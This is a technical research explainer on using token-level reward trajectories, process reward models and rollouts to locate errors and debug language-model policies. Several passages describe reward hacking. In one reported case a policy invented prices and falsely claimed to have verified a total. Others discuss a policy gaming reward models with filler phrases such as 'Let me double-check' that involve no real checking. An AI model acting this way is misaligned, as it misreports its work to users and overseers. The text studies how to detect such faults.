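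*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also concludes that step labels remain particularly important for this benchmark. Its method improved on an ordinary step-supervised model by 9.2%, but the Qwen model trained with much more step supervision was the best overall. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a model on a language model's own evaluations, without human labels for steps or answers. Its F1 was 8 to 14 points higher than that of a language model prompted to judge the solutions.

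A language model that writes out its analysis before naming the wrong step can do better than any of the trajectories. OpenAI's o1-mini, given only a prompt, scored 87.9 in Zheng and colleagues' 2024 tests. Such a model can use the whole solution when judging a step, whereas an intermediate score is computed from only the text so far. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write this kind of analysis, with a verdict on each step and on the final answer. The reward depends only on the final verdict, but checking the steps can help the model get that verdict right. A trajectory takes much less compute because it requires no generated text.

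### IPVRM's results on the same benchmark

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, IPVRM, the implicit reward trained at every prefix, has a higher average F1 than the ordinary implicit reward. It scores 39.1 against 25.4 with Qwen3 0.6B, and 45.6 against 42.2 with Qwen3 8B.

IPVRM's 45.6 can't be compared directly with TCRM's 44.9 because the two papers used different base models and training data. Gao and colleagues trained IPVRM on their own policy's solutions, which mark each reasoning action with a tag, so ProcessBench also tests whether it can handle an unfamiliar format. They also turned scores into verdicts differently, by applying σ to the sum of log-ratios within each step. The ordinary implicit reward has an F1 of 43.2 in one paper and 42.2 in the other, so it doesn't provide a common baseline.

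How the scores are read affects how well they locate errors. When Gao and colleagues used the sum over the whole prefix instead of the sum over the current step alone, IPVRM's F1 with Qwen3 0.6B fell from 39.1 to 32.1. The sum over a step is the change in the prefix sum across that step, so this result supports using changes to find errors, as Nikulkov does.

They also varied how much the loss emphasized different parts of a solution. With Qwen3 0.6B, more weight on early prefixes raised F1 to 40.1, while more weight on late ones lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting was better for choosing the best of several complete solutions to MATH-500 problems, with 46.5% accuracy compared with 43.1% for early weighting. A model tuned to pick good final answers may therefore be worse at finding the first mistake.

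### Testing single-token increments

ProcessBench scores whole steps, so it doesn't show whether the model can identify a single decisive token. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly with IPVRM and the Qwen3 0.6B policy. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points and created a separate branch for each of the five most likely next tokens, for a total of 2,500 branches. The policy then completed each branch once, and a program checked the answer.

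The increment at the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The value of the whole prefix predicted success better, with an AUC of 0.64. This means a randomly chosen successful branch had a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC pools branches from different problems, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing easy problems. Increments benefit much less from recognizing easy problems because each one compares two prefixes of the same solution.

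A correlation of 0.02 looks like proof that the increments are useless, but even perfect increments would have a low correlation in this test. A single completion either succeeds or fails, mostly because of what happens after the added token. If a perfect increment is unrelated to the chance of success beforehand, its correlation with the outcome is

typical change in the chance of success / standard deviation of the outcome

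where the typical change is also a standard deviation. The policy solved 33.2% of MATH-500 problems, so the outcome has a standard deviation of √(0.332 × 0.668) = 0.47. If a token typically changed the chance of success by one percentage point, perfect increments would have a correlation of 0.01 / 0.47 = 0.02, which is what Gao and colleagues found.

Using many completions would make the test much more sensitive. The last column estimates the correlation for the rollout test described earlier, with 256 completions before each token and 256 after it.

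| Typical change from one token | Perfect increments, one outcome | Perfect increments, 256 completions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 points | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 10 points | 0.21 | 0.92 |

If the 2,500 branches were independent, the correlation would have a standard error of 0.02, so the true value could be zero or as high as 0.06. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because five branches share each prefix. The result is consistent with useless increments, and also with perfect ones if tokens typically matter by no more than about three points. If the tested tokens usually matter much more than that, the result counts against the increments.

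They might, because the test included tokens that the policy would rarely choose. In a separate check, Gao and colleagues found that an average of only 1.33 tokens per position had a probability of at least 10%. Most of the five candidates were therefore unlikely. An unlikely token can change the expected outcome more than a likely one, though many unlikely tokens are just different wordings.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the increment isn't a faithful estimate of long-term success and use it only as a local training signal. Their result may not apply to TCRM, because IPVRM's increments aren't differences between predictions. No one appears to have published the same test for TCRM.

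### Token, sentence or step?

Nikulkov suggests combining token-level changes over sentences or steps, because single tokens might be too noisy. The change over a step is the difference between two scores, however many tokens lie between them. If the errors in those scores are independent, this difference is no noisier than the change at a single token, while the real changes build up over the step.

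The Llama-based TCRM's averages on the Skywork data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If each score has an independent error of about 0.17 points, as estimated earlier, the difference between any two scores has about 0.24 points of noise. If the real changes are spread evenly over the response, the gap between intermediate and final scores suggests a change of about 0.07 points at a typical token.

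| Length | Typical real change | Noise | Real share of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.07 | 0.24 | 8% |
| 20 tokens, about a sentence | 0.31 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 50 tokens, about a step | 0.49 | 0.24 | 80% |

Errors at neighboring tokens are probably similar, which would make longer stretches less reliable than they appear in the table. Real changes in the score are also uneven, and a decisive token, such as the wrong number in the algebra solution, can cause a drop far larger than the noise.

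Researchers have measured how well these trajectories locate errors only down to individual steps, where the results are modest even for models trained on math. Sentence-level changes may locate errors in other kinds of text, but there is no comparable test. For single tokens, the evidence for TCRM consists of selected examples, so a sharp drop is a reason to check the surrounding passage, not proof that the token is wrong.

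## How could trajectories be used to debug a policy?

Developers could use reward trajectories to find where a policy's responses go wrong, then change its training to fix the problem. Nikulkov proposes this but doesn't test it. He suggests that a safety-focused reward model should give unsafe content negative increments, and that unexpected increments could reveal problems in training. He lists correcting safety violations as future work. No published study appears to have tested whether reward trajectories help developers find and fix a policy's faults, and the closest precedent comes from a video game.

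### Debugging a game agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examines an agent trained with PPO to play CoinRun, a game where it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

The researchers looked for moments when an action had turned out much better or worse than the value function predicted. This happens when either something unlikely occurs or the prediction was wrong. They found two wrong predictions. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a shape in the background for a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behavior.

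The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, an enemy blocked the agent's view of a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid. An unlucky random choice of action often contributed to the failure.

To get these explanations, the researchers also had to trace the values back to objects on the screen. They then checked their interpretation by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Collisions with buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels after the edit, up from 0.37%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed.

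A second agent, trained on only 100 levels, had a misleading value function. Its value rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorized how many steps remained. The agent completed nearly all its training levels but only about 63% of new ones. A reward model's scores could mislead in a similar way if they depended on a response's length or format. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that learned value functions failed to fit the true values, so developers should check a trajectory's accuracy before using it.

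### Increments and attributions

The score can also fall before the harmful instructions appear. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request nine times in ten, for a final score of 2, and otherwise complies, for a final score of −8. The expected final reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. One response begins "Sure, here's how" and then gives the instructions. If the policy always complies after this opening, a perfect prediction of the final reward falls from 1 to −8 at the opening and stays there throughout the instructions.

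The unsafe content therefore has increments of zero, contrary to Nikulkov's suggestion. The score falls earlier, at the point where the unsafe content becomes inevitable.

An attribution method, such as Shapley values, instead divides a known final score among the parts of a response. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0 to an empty response and to the opening alone, and −8 to the instructions with or without the opening. Adding the opening never changes the score, so the opening gets a Shapley value of 0 and the instructions get −8.

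The increment shows where the response starts to go wrong, which makes it more useful for fixing the policy, while the attribution is more useful for checking the reward model because it identifies the text that the model penalizes.

### A possible procedure

Nobody appears to have tried the following procedure as a whole, but researchers have used most of its parts separately:

1. Measure how accurately the scores rank held-out pairs at several positions in the response.
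2. Sample many responses to one prompt and score every token.
3. Add up the increments in each sentence.
4. Collect the sentences with the largest rises and falls.
5. Generate many continuations from just before and just after each of these sentences.
6. Decide whether the cause is a fault of the policy, a fault of the reward model or an unlikely continuation.

The pairs in the first step should resemble the policy's own responses, and both scores in a pair should come from the same token position. If accuracy is near 50% over the first quarter of the response, developers should ignore score changes there.

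Using one prompt at a time avoids the arbitrary offset between prompts. The end-of-sequence token needs separate treatment because scores from Nikulkov's trained models often make a large jump there that shouldn't be attributed to the last sentence.

Picking the largest changes also tends to pick noise. For example, 200 responses of 25 sentences each give 5,000 changes to choose from. The noise estimated earlier for the Llama-based TCRM is about 0.24 points per difference, so the largest of 5,000 purely random changes would be about 0.9 points, or about three times the typical real change over a sentence. A moderate fall that recurs at similar sentences in many responses is therefore better evidence than one extreme fall. Developers should also test some randomly chosen sentences, because the fourth step misses every error that the scores don't reflect.

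### Checking a change with rollouts

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes pivotal token search, a way to find decisive tokens without a reward model. The method estimates the chance of success after a token by sampling rollouts and checking their answers with a program. A token is pivotal if it changes this chance by more than a set threshold.

The report illustrates this with GPT-4o's solution to a math problem. The chance of success, estimated from 529 completions for each token, was 31% at the start. It rose sharply when the model wrote "negative", a token with a probability of 31%, and fell again at "(a", which had a probability of 12%. The report marks changes of at least 20 percentage points.

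Testing every token this way takes a lot of compute. With 64 rollouts at each of 500 tokens, a single response needs 32,000 continuations. If the chance of success is 50%, each estimate still has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 9. Even if no token mattered, about 12 of the 500 would seem to change the chance of success by 20 points or more.

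The search needs fewer continuations because it tests long segments first. It estimates the chance of success at both ends of a segment, splits the segment if the difference is large enough, and repeats this until it reaches single tokens. If only one token in 500 matters, the search needs estimates at about 11 prefixes, or roughly 700 continuations at 64 per prefix. However, it can miss a rise and a fall that cancel within a segment. For example, it would discard both "negative" and "(a" if they were in the same segment and their opposite effects were about equal in size.

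A trajectory could help choose which sentences to test. Testing ten sentences, with 256 continuations before and 256 after each, would take 5,120 continuations and give each difference a standard error of about 4 points. Running the segment search on 200 responses would take about 140,000. The smaller test is useful only if the ten sentences chosen from the trajectory include the changes that matter, and nobody has shown that they do.

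If a program can't check the answer to a task, developers would have to compare the reward model's average final scores for the rollouts. This would show whether an intermediate score correctly predicts the final score, but not whether the final score is right. To check that, people or another independent judge would have to assess a sample of the completed responses.

### Deciding on the cause

Comparing the three measurements narrows down the cause of a change:

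| Intermediate score | Average final score of continuations | Independent judgment | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Worse | A fault of the policy, or an unlikely continuation |
| Rises or falls | Stays the same | Stays the same | A wrong intermediate score |
| Rises | Rises | No better, or worse | A final score that rewards the wrong thing |

To separate the two causes in the first row, developers need to know how often the policy makes that choice. Suppose a token with a probability of p leads to a chance of success of V₁, while the alternatives average V₂. By the earlier formula, its increment is (1 − p)(V₁ − V₂), but removing the token would raise the policy's overall chance of success by p(V₂ − V₁). If V₂ − V₁ is 50 percentage points, the results are:

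| Probability of the token | Increment | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −49 points | 1 point |
| 50% | −25 points | 25 points |

The rare token has the larger fall but matters far less for average performance, so developers who sort by the size of the fall would look first at unlucky samples. Rare choices are still worth checking when the result is dangerous, since one harmful response in 50 may be unacceptable.

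A rise in the score can also reveal a fault. In the GPT-4o example, the score rose when the model happened to choose "negative", but it had a 66% probability of choosing "product" instead. The rise therefore shows that the model usually makes a worse choice at that point.

Even a real fault in the policy may not be a factual or logical error. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that pivotal tokens often "are not actual mistakes". In one of its examples, cross-multiplying an equation and multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn are equally valid, but cross-multiplying is more reliable for this model. The researchers turned such tokens into preference pairs, each with one token that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it. This round of training used about 250,000 examples, mainly multiple-choice questions, math and code. The researchers selected questions that the model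 solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. They believe this training helped Phi-4, but that section of the report doesn't isolate its effect.

Drops in the score are harder to interpret when an agent uses tools. *ROSS* (2026), a method for training models on their own rollouts, distinguishes a defective action from an unmet requirement in the environment and from a reasonable probe that came back negative. A good predictor's score could fall in all three cases, although only the first is clearly an error in the action. The method also separates errors from omissions, because an omission has no token to mark. The score can fall for an omission only at a later token, such as the one where the response moves on without the missing step.

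Some faults are spread across many steps of a rollout. *SearchArt* (2026), which compares successful and failed rollouts of a search agent, found that the agent tended to search too much. Each extra search might lower the expected reward only slightly, so developers would need to compare whole rollouts to notice the pattern.

If developers can identify decisive steps, they still need to know whether finding them helps with repairs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which looks for the critical failure in an agent's log, tests this by giving the same repair-hint generator a critical step from either its own method or a simpler one and keeping everything else fixed. Developers could use the same test to compare steps chosen from a reward trajectory with randomly chosen steps.

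### When the reward model is at fault

Whole-response checks take less compute than rollouts and should come first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking average response length during training and reading the 20 highest-scoring responses for shared habits, such as opening with "Great question!" or hedging excessively. It also recommends comparing the policy's responses with those of the starting model on held-out prompts. If the reward keeps rising but the policy's win rate doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

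*AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a language model to sort suspicious high-reward rollouts by cause: reward hacking, mistakes by the judge, errors in the environment or overly permissive scoring rules. In one procurement task, the policy invented prices for grocery items that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. Finding the sentence where the score rose would not by itself show that the prices were invented.

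Developers can test the effect of a stock phrase by deleting it and scoring the whole response again. If the final score falls but independent judges don't prefer the original, the reward model overrates the phrase. This test compares only final scores, so it works even if the intermediate scores are inaccurate.

It also finds habits that an accurate trajectory wouldn't show. Suppose "Great question!" adds 2 points to the final score. The increment at the phrase is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the policy uses it in 10% of responses, but zero if the policy uses it in every response, because the expected final reward then already includes the 2 points. Likewise, if every response is 600 tokens long, no token makes the response longer than expected, so length doesn't raise the intermediate scores, even if the reward model gives much higher scores to long responses.

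Editing a phrase helps only if someone already suspects it. Because a trajectory predicts the reward model's final score, it will not flag harmful text that the reward model fails to penalize. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that learned reward functions may not accurately reflect what users want, so developers need to audit them.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model.

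The models' rankings differed widely. One ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. Eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, and seven did when it asked for the worst. Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to how often such words appear in rejected or unsafe training examples. A trajectory from such a model could fall at a harmless mention of one of these groups.

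They also compared the models' rankings of several thousand people, things and ideas with the votes of visitors to a website. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models' agreement averaged 0.29 with the website and 0.55 with one another. The voters weren't a representative sample, so a difference from their ranking isn't necessarily an error.

One of the ten models, ArmoRM, produced most of the preference labels in Nikulkov's data. It ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first on the list, and his reward models may have inherited some of its unusual preferences. However, these prompts are far from normal use, and the scores are for complete one-word answers, not tokens inside a longer response.

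Scoring a suspicious sentence with several reward models could reveal a quirk of one model, but not a bias they all share. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly, so the comparison should include a model with a different base and different training data.

Researchers could also train a probe on the policy's own hidden states to predict, partway through a response, whether the answer will be correct or safe. These hidden states directly determine the policy's next-token probabilities, so they may contain better information about how it will continue than a separate reward model does. If people or a program supplied the labels, the probe would also avoid errors in the reward model's final scores. But it would need its own labels and would have to be retrained whenever the policy's hidden states changed. Like a trajectory,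 it would predict the outcome without explaining it.

### When the policy changes

A trajectory can become inaccurate as training changes the policy. Developers can check for this using responses they have already sampled. If the scores are still accurate, the average score at the first token should match the average final score over all responses to the prompt. Suppose these averages are 1.0 and 2.5 over 200 responses, and the gap between a response's two scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. The average gap is then 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.14, so the first scores are clearly too low for this policy. A match wouldn't prove that later scores are accurate.

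A simple attempt to fix this by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's recent responses can make matters worse. In Gao and colleagues' tests of IPVRM, the reward model's accuracy with Llama 3.2 1B quickly fell towards chance, and the policy trained with it ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

They attribute the problem to unbalanced labels. The recent solutions to a prompt are nearly all correct if it is easy and nearly all wrong if it is hard. They tried two corrections. The first weights each solution by how unusual its result is. If μ is the share of correct solutions to a prompt, a correct solution has a weight of 1 − μ and an incorrect one a weight of μ. With nine correct solutions and one incorrect one, the correct solutions have a total weight of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the incorrect one.

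The second correction adds ln(μ / (1 − μ)) to the score inside the loss to account for the prompt's difficulty, so that training concentrates on surprising results, such as a wrong answer to an easy prompt. Either correction stabilized the reward model, and using both worked best. With Qwen3 0.6B, the final policy averaged 16.7% on reasoning problems with both corrections and 15.4% with neither, so unbalanced updates were less damaging for this model.

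The corrections also change what the scores mean. Leaving out IPVRM's margin, the score that minimizes the corrected loss for a prefix with a chance of success p is

ln(p / (1 − p)) − 2 × ln(μ / (1 − μ))

For a prefix with an average chance of success, p equals μ. Its score should be −2.2 if the policy solves the problem 90% of the time, and +2.2 if the policy solves it 10% of the time. The scores can still rank prefixes of the same prompt, but an average prefix has a lower score on an easy problem than on a hard one.

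Developers could change TCRM's update by freezing one copy of the reward model to supply final scores and training a second copy to predict those scores on the current policy's responses. This would need no new labels and would keep the standard for a good response fixed. It would lose the memory savings from using one model for both jobs, but developers could train the second copy only when they wanted to debug the policy.

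Updating the predictor would hide some faults even if the new version were accurate. Once the policy opens every response with "Great question!", a newly trained predictor's score would not rise at that phrase, but the score from a predictor trained when only 10% of responses used it might still rise by nearly 1.8 points. Developers could keep the older model to spot changes in the policy's habits and use the updated one to predict the policy's current results.

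### Training on the increments

Training the policy on the same increments that developers use to debug it creates another risk. Suppose "Let me double-check" raises the score by 0.5 because it used to precede a real check. The policy now writes the phrase without checking anything, and the score falls by 0.5 over the next sentence. If each token's advantage is its own increment, training makes the phrase more likely, although it added nothing to the final reward. If each token's advantage is the final reward minus the score before that token, the phrase gets no credit.

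As the empty phrase becomes more common, a rise in the score at that phrase becomes weaker evidence that the policy is checking its work. Training the reward model on the new responses might eventually remove the rise, but by then the policy may have learned another such phrase.

Gao and colleagues' experiments give limited evidence on this risk. Their full method trains the policy partly on the increments of likely next tokens, including ones it didn't choose. For all four base models, accuracy averaged over training was slightly higher with this method than with the version that trained only on chosen tokens (23.5% compared with 23.0% for Qwen3 0.6B, for example). The reward model's scores for the responses also rose, so there was no sign that the policy was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. But the method also used a program to check the final answers and kept updating the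 reward model. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the increments located errors as well after training as before.

It is safer to reserve one reward model for debugging and never train the policy on its scores. The policy could then exploit the debugging model only through weaknesses that model shares with the one used in training, so the two should differ as much as possible in their data and base model.
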